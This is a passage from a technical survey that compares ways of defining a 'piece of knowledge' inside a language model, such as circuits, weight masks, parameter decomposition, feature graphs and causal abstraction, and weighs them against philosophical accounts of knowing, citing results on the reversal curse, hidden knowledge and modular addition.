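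Some information seems to follow from a rule and some doesn't, and the results on capacity show that the second kind takes up room that better training can't free. This distinction is about what a model has to learn, whereas the mechanisms inside the network look more like a gradient. They range from parts that matter for one passage, to detectors used in some sums, to heads used in nearly every task, and most answers draw on several of these at once. Definition 4 doesn't measure where a part falls on this gradient, because a part can be widely used even if its output is fixed, or narrowly used even if its output varies.

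Whether a new case follows from old ones matters more for Yang and colleagues' plan than how specialised the parts are. The detectors for 36 + 59 may be nearly as specialised as a Beijing neuron, but Xu and colleagues' argument about stored examples applies to them, since a note that 36 + 59 = 95 helps little with 47 + 85.

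## Could knowledge be defined by weights or algorithms instead?

Yang and colleagues build their circuits from heads and neurons, which are the parts that engineers gave the network. Training may divide up what the network learns along quite different lines. Researchers have therefore tried other units: sets of weights, learned features and whole algorithms. ("Weights" here means the network's parameters, not the edge weights of Definition 1.)

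Suppose a model uses the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas in two texts, "The capital of Texas is Austin" and "The capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin". Yang and colleagues count this as the same piece of knowledge if the computation graphs for the two texts contain matching subgraphs, with the same heads and neurons at the same depths.

### The smallest set of weights

Yang and colleagues considered equating a circuit with the smallest set of parameters that causes it. Unlike a computation graph, which exists only for a particular text, a set of parameters belongs to the model itself. They rejected the idea because circuits are easier to operate on and use in proofs, and neurons and heads can serve several functions.

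The point about shared neurons is weaker than it looks. A neuron in GPT-2 Small has 768 weights for reading the hidden vector and 768 for writing to it, and a set of weights can include some of these without the rest. The matching rule can't split a neuron this way.

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, made an early attempt to find such sets. They took small collections of related facts, such as that a cafe is a type of restaurant, and trained a mask that decides for each weight whether to remove it. The mask minimises

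$$\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{suppress}}+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{facts}}+\lambda_3\mathcal L_{\text{text}}+\lambda_4\mathcal L_{\text{size}}$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{suppress}}$ is lowest when the remaining network gives every token the same probability as the answer to a target fact. $\mathcal L_{\text{facts}}$ and $\mathcal L_{\text{text}}$ penalise any change in its predictions on other facts and on ordinary text, and $\mathcal L_{\text{size}}$ penalises removing many weights. The table shows GPT-2 Small's average perplexity for seven collections of 11 to 19 facts each:

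| What they removed | Share removed | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Weights chosen by the mask | 1.4% | 753.3 | 73.0 | 38.2 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | 186.7 | 87.8 | 39.9 |
| Neurons chosen by the mask | 4.7% | 878.3 | 95.4 | 41.8 |

Removing individual weights suppressed the target facts and left everything else nearly intact, while removing whole neurons did more damage elsewhere. This supports Yang and colleagues' worry about shared neurons, but it also suggests that defining knowledge as a set of weights can avoid this problem.

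The sets are hardly minimal, though. Bayazit and colleagues searched the upper half of the layers, which in GPT-2 Small contain about 42 million weights, so 1.4% of them is roughly 600,000 for at most 19 facts. At 2 bits per parameter, these could hold over a million bits. A mask trained to break certain answers may also select weights whose removal disrupts recall rather than the weights that store the facts. However, when Bayazit and colleagues fine-tuned the reduced models on a different test, the models still struggled with questions that required the missing knowledge.

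On this definition, the two Texas sentences involve the same piece of knowledge if removing one small set of weights breaks both answers and little else. Removing a set that linked Dallas to Texas would break only the second answer, so that set would be a separate piece of knowledge.

### Dividing up all the weights at once

Bayazit and colleagues had to choose the facts in advance. Parameter decomposition instead splits all of a network's weights into pieces, and people work out afterwards what each piece does. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) set three aims: the pieces should add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. Its method estimated how important each piece was and kept the top few. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) had the same aims but used smaller pieces and trained a function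 to predict which ones the network needs for a given input.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a full language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

$$W\approx\sum_c \vec U_c\vec V_c^{\top}$$

where each term is a subcomponent that reads one direction of the incoming vector, $\vec V_c$, and writes one direction, $\vec U_c$. For every token, a second network gives each subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by some number between $g_c$ and 1, and penalises any change in the model's output. If $g_c=0$, the subcomponent should be harmless whether it is off, on or anywhere in between. Some of these numbers are random, and an adversary picks others to do as much damage as possible. Further penalties keep the number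 of important subcomponents low.

The adversary in Bushnaq and colleagues' test prevents a trivial solution. Without it, someone could invent a separate set of weights for each training text, fit it to reproduce the model's output on that text, and declare all the other sets unimportant there. The outputs would all match the model's, but we would learn nothing about the network from these sets. They fail the test because the output is ruined as soon as the adversary switches on some of the supposedly unimportant sets. Definition 3 has no similar safeguard against giving every text its own class.

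The finished decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, with an average of 205 important at each token. The method didn't use more when eight times as many were available, so the count at least isn't an artefact of how many were available. But the subcomponents don't fully account for the model's predictions. Keeping only the important ones raised the model's prediction error from 2.71 to about 3, roughly the error the original model had after a tenth of its training.

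Many subcomponents were spread across several attention heads. In one layer, a single pair of subcomponents made several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the pair's contribution destroyed that attention in all of them. So no single head in this model has the role of the previous-token head in Yang and colleagues' induction circuit.

Bushnaq and colleagues traced how a model predicts pronouns and brackets, but not how it predicts facts. After "The princess lost", the model predicted "her" with a probability of 0.586, and they found 150 subcomponents that mattered for this prediction. Of these, 95 also mattered at the same positions after "The prince lost", where the model predicted "his". By this measure, two texts can share most of a computation but not all of it, so we would have to decide how much overlap counts as the same piece of knowledge.

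They also found a much smaller circuit for "her". Its six subcomponents predicted the word with a probability of 0.895 with everything else off, higher than the full model's. But when the adversary could switch other subcomponents back on, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six do nothing to suppress pathways that favour other words. Researchers often test a circuit by running it alone, as Yao and colleagues did, but a circuit can pass that test and still leave out most of what the model does.

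### One athlete, one sport

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) came closer to the running example by decomposing GPT-2 Small on the facts that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. In the first MLP layer, two subcomponents were active only for Bryant and one only for Woods. Suppressing either athlete's subcomponents made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on the other fact. This is weak evidence that the Woods subcomponent is specific to that fact, because the comparison was a single sentence about Bryant. The subcomponent might also serve other golfers or other facts about Woods. Christensen and Smith did, however, also check the edit on 100 synthetic facts.

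After the edit that suppressed Woods's sport, the model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods". The edited weights therefore cover only the direction from athlete to sport. If capitals work the same way, "The capital of Texas is Austin" and "Austin is the capital of Texas" depend on different pieces of knowledge.

They also decomposed a toy induction head. Each matrix used to find the token to copy needed one subcomponent, but the matrix that carries the copied token's identity had 11, with about five active at a time. Copying "tiger" and copying "button" can therefore use partly different weights within the same head. Yang and colleagues' rule counts the whole head, so it treats the two as the same.

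Weights can be divided up in more than one way. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition from different random starting points, the closest-matching subcomponents had an average similarity of 0.28, where 1 means identical and untrained subcomponents score 0.01. They suspect that many decompositions may be equally good. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, narrow the choice by tying each piece of a weight matrix to a feature of the model's activations. They gave a language model four examples that activate a piece and one that doesn't belong, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For one matrix in Gemma 2 2B, it was right 62% of the time with their pieces and 20% of the time, the same as chance, with pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method. Their pieces are easier to interpret, but this doesn't show that they are the only possible ones.

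### Features in place of neurons

One could also define a piece of knowledge as a subgraph whose nodes are the sparse features that a second network extracts from a model's activations. Two texts would then involve the same piece of knowledge if the same features are active in both and contribute to the answer in the same way.

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, studied this in Gemma 2 2B with the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph had 1,182 features, too many to read, so Birardi and Paulo sorted them by running the model on a few related prompts and recording where each feature was most active. They labelled one feature as promoting "capital" because in other prompts it was most active on "the" or "as", just before "capital". In the Dallas prompt alone, it looked like a detector for the word "is".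 The feature was also active at "is" in "The capital city of Texas is Austin", so the two texts share at least this feature, though it was about seven times as strong in the second.

The procedure put 458 features into eight groups, including "Texas", "Austin" and "Say (Austin)". Birardi and Paulo then tested the groups by swapping states. For example, they suppressed Indiana's groups and amplified Minnesota's while the model completed a prompt about the state containing Fort Wayne, and the answer changed from Indianapolis to Saint Paul. In the June 2026 revision of the study, such swaps worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. They worked for 0.7% with random features matched for number and layer, and for 4.2% with the features that most influenced the output. Hand-labelled groups did no better than the automatic ones. With Austin as the target, the hand-labelled groups succeeded for 38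 of 49 states and the automatic groups succeeded for 40.

In three of the four subject areas that Birardi and Paulo tried, the random features used as controls suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but they didn't steer the model to the intended new answer. Because even random features can suppress an answer, an ablation test that measures only damage needs a control of the same size in the same layers. A swap that produces a predicted answer is stronger evidence.

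Birardi and Paulo used a lenient criterion to reach 72.8%, counting a pair as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked at any of several strengths. They also searched over strengths for the controls. Amplifying "Say (Austin)" is also bound to favour "Austin". A swap that changes only the state is more informative, since the model then has to get from Texas to Austin by itself. Success also varied with the subject, from 77.8% for book authors to 18.9% for painters' first names.

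A definition based on features depends on choices at every stage. Birardi and Paulo set the thresholds for their groups by hand and did not measure how much these affect the results. Only about half of the influence from the prompt to the answer passed through the groups. Their graphs also hold attention fixed, so they don't explain why a head attends to "Dallas". *ADAG* (2026), which describes feature groups automatically, includes a graph for the same question in Llama 3.1 8B. Many groups in that graph have labels about other states and capitals but hardly affect the answer. Whether they count as part of the model's knowledge about Texas would depend on where the threshold is set.

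Even the number of features is partly a choice. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained two sets of features of different sizes on their small model, 57% of the features in the smaller set had more than one match in the larger set. A single "Texas" feature could become several in a larger set, so one piece of knowledge could be counted as several.

### Same algorithm, different parts

Causal abstraction identifies a computation by its algorithm, regardless of which parts of the network perform it. The general idea is older than language models. Barez and colleagues mention research from the 1990s that sorted a recurrent network's hidden vectors into a few states and described the network as a simple machine that moves between them.

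Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, give a formal version. The algorithm has variables, and a mapping $\tau$ links each variable to a group of activations in the network and translates those activations into a value. If a variable $A$ depends on other variables $P$, the mapping is consistent when

$$\tau_A\big(\text{network}(h)\big)=\text{algorithm}\big(\tau_P(h)\big)$$

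for the activations $h$ linked to $P$. Running the network and then translating must give the same value as translating first and then running the algorithm. The two must also agree under intervention: if someone gives a variable the value it has on another input, and replaces the linked activations with those from that input, the network should give the answer that the algorithm predicts. The share of such tests in which it does is called intervention interchange accuracy.

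For the Dallas prompt, a natural algorithm has two steps:

$$\text{state}=f(\text{city}),\qquad \text{answer}=g(\text{state})$$

Suppose we think a particular hidden vector holds the state. We run the model on the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, save that vector, and put it into the Dallas run. The algorithm now has California as the state, so it predicts "Sacramento". Adding Miami as a third city gives six ordered swaps. If the model gives the predicted capital in five of them, the accuracy is 5/6, or 83%.

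Even six out of six would not prove that the vector holds the state, because the swap would also produce "Sacramento" if the vector held only the capital. To test which it holds, we could put the Oakland vector into a run on "The largest city in the state containing Dallas is". The answer should change from Houston to Los Angeles if the vector holds the state, but stay Houston if the vector holds only the capital and the model works out the largest city some other way.

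This approach shows most clearly what the two Texas sentences share. If the vector for the state in one run can replace the vector for the state in the other, the sentences share the step from state to capital, and only the Dallas sentence needs the step from city to state. The vectors can be in different layers, as long as the mapping covers both. It could also match the Qwen models that recall capitals with two or three heads, or the alternative paths to "German" in Llama, which Yang and colleagues' rule has to treat as separate.

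However, a single fact has little structure for causal abstraction to test. "The capital of Texas is Austin" on its own corresponds to a table with one row and no intermediate variable. Any network that gives the right answer implements that table, so the definition becomes equivalent to the behavioural one that Yang and colleagues rejected. Causal abstraction is much better suited to procedures, whose intermediate steps can be swapped.

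### How many explanations fit one network?

The ambiguity between state and capital matters because more tests don't always remove such ambiguities. Méloux and colleagues checked how extensive they are in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and the question is which one it uses.

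They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. They also started with two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect accuracy under intervention, including at least one for each algorithm.

No network had exactly one reading, and the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700.

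Méloux and colleagues did not require a circuit to be minimal, so some of the 85 explanations might differ only by an unnecessary connection. But they report that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one, and having one fewer connection would be a poor reason to accept a completely different algorithm.

Another reply is that real models do many things at once, which leaves less room for alternative explanations. This has some support, since the number of explanations fell as networks learned up to four logic gates together, but it didn't fall further beyond four. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They don't claim this is true of language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should show why.

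Stricter tests would help. Unlike interchange intervention accuracy, full causal abstraction requires the algorithm to account for all of the network's states, and requires a causal reason for leaving any part out. Bushnaq and colleagues' adversary is similarly strict and rejects circuits like the one with six subcomponents, but their decompositions still differed from one random start to the next.

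Finally, one can accept several explanations as long as each predicts and controls the network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that assume different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Accepting several explanations is good enough for an engineer who wants to change an answer, but it can be a problem for Yang and colleagues, whose cost formula adds up pieces of knowledge, because different decompositions can contain different numbers of pieces.

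Yang and colleagues' definition avoids part of the problem. For a given network, text, formula and threshold, exactly one set of edges is non-negligible. The hundreds of readings don't affect Definition 3 either, because it requires a meaning only for a circuit's inputs and outputs. How to divide the edges into circuits remains open. You also can't tell from a list of heads and neurons whether the network calculates a product or looks it up. Someone has to interpret what the heads and neurons compute, and Yang and colleagues then have to choose among the readings like everyone else.

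| Definition | The two Texas sentences involve the same piece if… | What it fixes | What it leaves to choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence-class circuit | their graphs contain matching subgraphs | Heads and neurons as the units, at particular tokens | Formula and threshold for edge weights, size of classes, judge of meaning |
| Weights found by a mask | removing the same small set breaks both answers and little else | A set of weights that doesn't depend on the text | Facts to suppress, facts to protect, strength of each penalty |
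| Parameter decomposition | mostly the same subcomponents matter in both | Pieces that add up to the network, with unimportant ones harmless in any combination | Penalties, strength of the adversary, random start, how much overlap is enough |
| Subgraph of features | the same features produce the answer in both | Features as the units, once the second network exists | Number of features, grouping rules, thresholds |
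| Algorithm | swapping a variable between the two runs has the predicted effect | Agreement under intervention, whichever parts do the work | Candidate algorithm, mapping to activations, prompts to test |

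## Is having such a circuit the same as knowing something?

These definitions all divide up a network's computation. But when we say that a student knows that Beijing is the capital of China, we usually mean that she can use that fact. She can answer differently worded questions about it, infer that China's parliament probably meets there, and change her other answers if the capital moves. On a functional account, knowing a fact means being able to use it in these ways, whatever the mechanism.

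### Five definitions and a platypus

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions on a language model. They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. In the table, $p$ is a statement, and a model believes $p$ if its confidence in $p$ is high compared with the alternatives.

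| Definition | A model knows $p$ if… | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | $p$ is true, and the model believes $p$, everything that follows from $p$, and nothing that implies $p$ is false | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | $p$ is true, the model believes it, and there is a justification, such as a source in the training data or sound reasoning | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
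| Knowledge as basic | $p$ is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | $p$ is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Prediction | the model probably knows $p$ in the sense of the first row, and probably also knows the relevant statements that follow | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

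The respondents rated simpler wordings, without the requirement about everything that follows from $p$. Only 11% of the philosophers and 34% of the computer scientists thought that the language models of the time knew anything.

The prediction row is closest to the functional account. Yang and colleagues' definition is closest to the knowledge bank, the least popular of the five, because it treats a model's knowledge as an inventory of items. But unlike the statements in a knowledge bank, these items are computations, many of which don't correspond to any statement.

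Fierro and colleagues tried the definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model's answers affirmed that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. The last two claims imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so the model failed the true-belief test. The model passed the justification test by giving a correct step-by-step explanation, and the prediction test because mammals mostly don't lay eggs.

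The true-belief test seems too strict. People who say that mammals don't lay eggs usually mean that mammals generally don't, and nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. For example, people can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing every theorem that follows from them. The looser prediction test has to specify which consequences are relevant. Its results also depend on which questions someone asks, since, as *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) points out, a fixed set of questions can't reveal knowledge outside its scope. A circuit that makes "mammals" more likely after "platypuses are" would count as knowledge regardless of what the model outputs about eggs.

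### A circuit for a falsehood

Suppose a model trained on inaccurate websites says that the capital of Australia is Sydney (it is Canberra), and one neuron reliably produces that answer. Under the circuit definition, the neuron's circuit is specific knowledge, just like the one for Beijing. Four of the five definitions above don't count it as knowledge because the statement is false. Some AI researchers use "knowledge" more loosely. *KScope* (2025) has a category called "consistent wrong knowledge" for a model that settles on a single wrong answer.

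Yang and colleagues' edge weights measure correctness against the text, so the Sydney neuron helps on any text that repeats the mistake. Counting only helpful edges and using only accurate texts wouldn't quite add a truth condition, because "Many people think that the capital of Australia is Sydney" is accurate, and the neuron helps to predict its last word.

A direct truth condition would make knowledge depend on the world outside the network. If China moved its capital, a model would stop knowing what the capital is, although nothing inside it had changed. We accept this for people, but it means we couldn't establish what a network knows just by inspecting it.

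Truth isn't sufficient either, because an answer can be right by luck. In a standard example from philosophy, John mistakes a dog in a field for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. His belief is reasonable, and it happens to be true because there is a sheep hidden from his view, but most philosophers would deny that he knows it. In a simpler case, a language model that always answers "English" when asked for a person's mother tongue would be right about Bill Gates by luck.

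Looking inside the network can reveal this fault. If changing the name has no effect on the circuit, the name isn't part of the circuit's associated input, and the model isn't using any information about Gates. Fierro and colleagues describe how earlier researchers took a similar precaution by discarding facts that a model could still predict without critical parts of the question. But a defender of the functional account could find the same fault just by asking the model about Angela Merkel.

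### Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?

Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Models that learn this from questions about Cruise often can't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, as *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) recounts. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse, and often describe it as learning "A is B" without learning "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the test more carefully, as whether a model trained on a relation $A\,R\,B$ can produce $A$ when given $B$ and the inverse relation $R^{-1}$. Swapping the words may not give a valid inverse, since "roses are red" doesn't imply that red things are roses.

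The failure seems to come mainly from the order of words in training, not from a poor grasp of inverse relations, according to controlled experiments in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026). It also isn't inevitable. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues raised a one-billion-parameter model's success on reversal tasks from near zero to 50% by changing the training data.

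A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions may still store the fact twice. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) taught models facts about invented celebrities, then tested some of those facts in a direction the models had never seen. Models given ordinary next-word training failed almost completely. A BERT model that learned by filling in hidden words got 86.4% right. An ordinary left-to-right model got 45.0% right when each training example showed the passage with gaps and then in full. Both scores fell to zero when training never hid the name that the model later had to produce.

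Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations of MLP neurons at the point where the model gives its answer. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart in both kinds of model. In the left-to-right model, a simple classifier couldn't tell whether a change in activations came from switching to the reversed fact or to an unrelated one. They take this as a sign that the model stores a fact and its reverse as separate entries, though they allow that a more complex link could exist. But the model is about to produce a different name in each direction, so its activations should differ at that point even if it stored the relation only once, at an earlier position.

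If a model stores the two directions of a fact as separate entries, Yang and colleagues' definition describes the reversal curse quite well. The model can have the circuit from Cruise to Pfeiffer and lack the one from Pfeiffer to Cruise. The strict true-belief definition implies that such a model doesn't know who Cruise's mother is, which seems too harsh. The circuit definition has the opposite problem, because it doesn't connect the two circuits as knowledge of the same fact. This also happens within a single direction, as with the alternative paths to "German" in Llama and Qwen.

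The same question arises across languages, since the French name for Beijing is "Pékin" and a model may have a separate circuit for each name. Some evidence suggests that models share part of the process between languages. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. But a model can recognise a subject in every language and still recall a fact about it in only one. By the circuit definition, a model with a neuron for "Beijing" and none for "Pékin" would have one of two pieces of knowledge, although most of us would say that it knew the capital of China and couldn't say so in French.

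### The same ability in two models

Two people can both know that Beijing is the capital of China even though their brains differ in detail. Philosophers call this multiple realisability: different physical structures can support the same mental state. The two training methods for reversal may be an example. On the simplest set of invented facts, both produced models that were right at least 99.5% of the time. But in the BERT-style models, the classifier mostly confused a fact's reverse with other facts about the same subject, not with unrelated facts. (It isn't clear how to describe the difference, since the distances between activations suggested that the left-to-right model grouped facts by subject more strongly.)

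Yang and colleagues' matching rule works only within one model, so every new version of a model would have an entirely new set of pieces. That is a difficulty for a theory about moving knowledge between networks.

Different networks sometimes arrive at similar structures. Beckmann and Queloz discuss models that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves without seeing a board. In one of them, researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from the hidden vectors. When they changed that internal board, the model chose moves that were legal only on the changed board. Later research found very similar internal boards in larger models with different designs. This makes it more plausible that a looser matching rule could work across models, but Othello has a small board and fixed rules, and models may not converge in the same way when they learn facts about the world.

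A definition can also constrain the mechanism without naming its parts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) does this for a model's reports about itself. A report shows introspective awareness only if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes through a route inside the network, and follows the model's representation of that state as its own. These conditions rule out lucky guesses but allow many mechanisms. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) takes a similar approach to belief, testing whether internal representations of truth are accurate, affect behaviour, are logically coherent and work across subjects. Large models did well on the first two tests but only moderately on coherence. Under such a definition, two models could have the same knowledge without sharing any heads or neurons.

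### An answer the model never gives

The information in a network can also exceed what the network puts to use. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge of a fact by how well a score $S$ ranks right answers above wrong ones:

$$K_q=\frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q,\text{right})>S(q,\text{wrong})}{\text{number of pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

$K$ is the average of $K_q$ over different wordings $q$ of the question, and $K^*$ is 1 if $K=1$ and 0 otherwise. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its hidden vectors. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external score.

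They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using one wording per question. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the right answer if it hadn't come up. Their internal score came from a linear classifier, trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using a hidden vector. This score beat the best of three external scores by 40% on average, with gaps of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts.

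One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Ranking the answers by these probabilities gave a $K$ of 3/8. Asking the model whether each answer was true raised $K$ to 5/8, and the classifier reached 8/8.

Calling this perfect knowledge is a stretch. The classifier ranked the answers perfectly, but it gave even the top one, "Volvo Buses", only a 0.465 chance of being right. The researchers also supplied the answer, and picking a name from a list is easier than recalling it. Gekhman and colleagues themselves compare the models to a person with a word on the tip of their tongue. Part of the gap also disappeared when they asked the model to check an answer, which is another way of using information. Their definition covers every possible external score, and a better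 question might close more of the gap.

Still, someone with access to the hidden vectors can use this information. Choosing the sampled answer that the classifier scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the samples. On a functional account, the model has this information but doesn't fully know the fact, because it can't use the information to answer.

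The circuit definition doesn't match what people mean by knowing in two cases. First, suppose a neuron consistently raises the probability of "Volvo Buses" from one in a billion to one in a million. Its weight is $\ln 1000\approx6.9$, about five times the weight of the edge that raised "tiger" from 0.2 to 0.8. Its circuit counts as knowledge, although the model would almost never give the answer. Second, suppose a classifier reads information from a pattern that has no effect on the output. The edges that produce the pattern have zero weight, so the information belongs to no circuit.

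A model may also fail to answer because it doesn't recognise the subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features in Gemma 2 models that respond to names the model knows facts about, and others that respond to unfamiliar names such as "Michael Joordan". Strengthening the feature for unfamiliar names made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse nearly every question about unknown people and things, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. The feature did this partly by reducing the attention of later heads that extract facts about the subject. So recognising a name and recalling facts about it use separate mechanisms, though one can switch off the other. A model could have a working circuit for a player's birthplace and still say it doesn't know.

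### Is "knowledge" just a technical term here?

Yang and colleagues could reply that they never meant to analyse knowing. Physicists use "work" in a technical sense that excludes holding up a heavy suitcase, and this doesn't conflict with the ordinary sense of the word. The unusual plural "knowledges" also suggests a technical term, and others in the field say openly that they use the word this way. In *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) "do not attempt a philosophical definition". They count information as knowledge if it is organised, reusable beyond the situation it came from, and worth keeping for someone other than its producer.

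This reply deals with most of the mismatches, since a falsehood takes as much capacity to store as a truth, and a unit of computation needn't correspond to a proposition. But the reply also weakens the case for the definition, because Yang and colleagues introduced circuits by appealing to the ordinary idea that a model with a multiplication table lacks "actual knowledge of arithmetic". If the word is purely technical, that example can show only that a definition based on inputs and outputs is less useful, not that it is wrong.

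Circuits may not be the best unit for engineering either. Models use information in a prompt much more flexibly than information in their weights, so if the prompt contains the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", a model can often answer both who his mother is and who her son is. One stored sentence could then replace two circuits. A correction may also involve several circuits. Fierro and colleagues give the example of an edit that moves the footballer Lionel Messi to a new team. His league and country of residence should change too, although separate circuits may produce those answers. To keep a model's answers consistent, an engineer needs to know which circuits concern the same fact.

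### Structure as evidence of understanding

Having a circuit may be good evidence of what a model understands, even if it isn't the same as knowing. Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish three kinds. Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does for the bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects things through facts, such as the fact that Marie Curie was a physicist, and can include tracking changes, such as those on an Othello board. Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with a rule that generates them.

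Their main example of the third kind is a small network that learned the same wrap-round addition as Huang and colleagues' models. At first it memorised the training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data it got nearly everything right. Researchers found that it had come to represent each number as an angle on a circle and to add by combining rotations. It scores each possible answer $c$ to $a+b$ roughly in proportion to

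$$\sum_{k}\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}$$

where $k$ takes five values. For 55 + 71, every term reaches its maximum at $c=13$, because 126 is 13 more than 113. With $k=1$ alone, 12 and 14 would score almost as high. Larger values of $k$ give sharper peaks but also false ones, and the false peaks fall in different places for each $k$, so the sum singles out 13.

Someone who has found this circuit can predict that the network will add untested pairs correctly, which makes the circuit better evidence than a list of correct answers. A defender of the functional account can accept this, since the circuit matters for what it enables the network to do. The evidence is less decisive in large models, where Beckmann and Queloz find a "motley mix" of mechanisms working in parallel. They cite research on a circuit that correctly handles the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms can outweigh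 it, making the model less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are absurd. Finding the circuit therefore doesn't establish that the model will reason well.

These three kinds don't correspond to specific and abstract knowledge. The induction head is Yang and colleagues' main example of abstract knowledge, but Beckmann and Queloz say it falls short of principled understanding because it doesn't connect any facts.

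### Knowing that and knowing how

The split between specific and abstract knowledge looks more like the philosophers' distinction between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something. Fierro and colleagues associate knowing-how with Gilbert Ryle's 1949 work and limit their five definitions to knowing-that. Engineers make similar distinctions. *ExplicitLM* (2025) puts facts such as the height of the Eiffel Tower in an editable memory and treats grammar as implicit knowledge. Gao and colleagues use a version from cognitive science, in which declarative knowledge is what one can state and procedural knowledge is what one uses in skilled performance.

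Under Definition 4, a circuit that uses a fact can be abstract, and a circuit for a skill can be specific. Anyone can state the fact that opposite faces of a die add up to seven, but a circuit that used it would be abstract, because it would answer "6" for 1 and "5" for 2. Testing whether a number is prime is a skill, but the circuit for it counted as specific.

Knowing-that requires a true statement, while knowing-how requires doing something well enough, so someone who usually gets the wrong answer doesn't know how to multiply. Yang and colleagues judge both specific and abstract knowledge by how much a circuit affects the prediction of the next token. By that standard, even the Beijing neuron is closer to knowing-how, since it contributes to an ability to continue certain texts. Whether the model also knows that Beijing is the capital of China depends on what else it can do with the answer.
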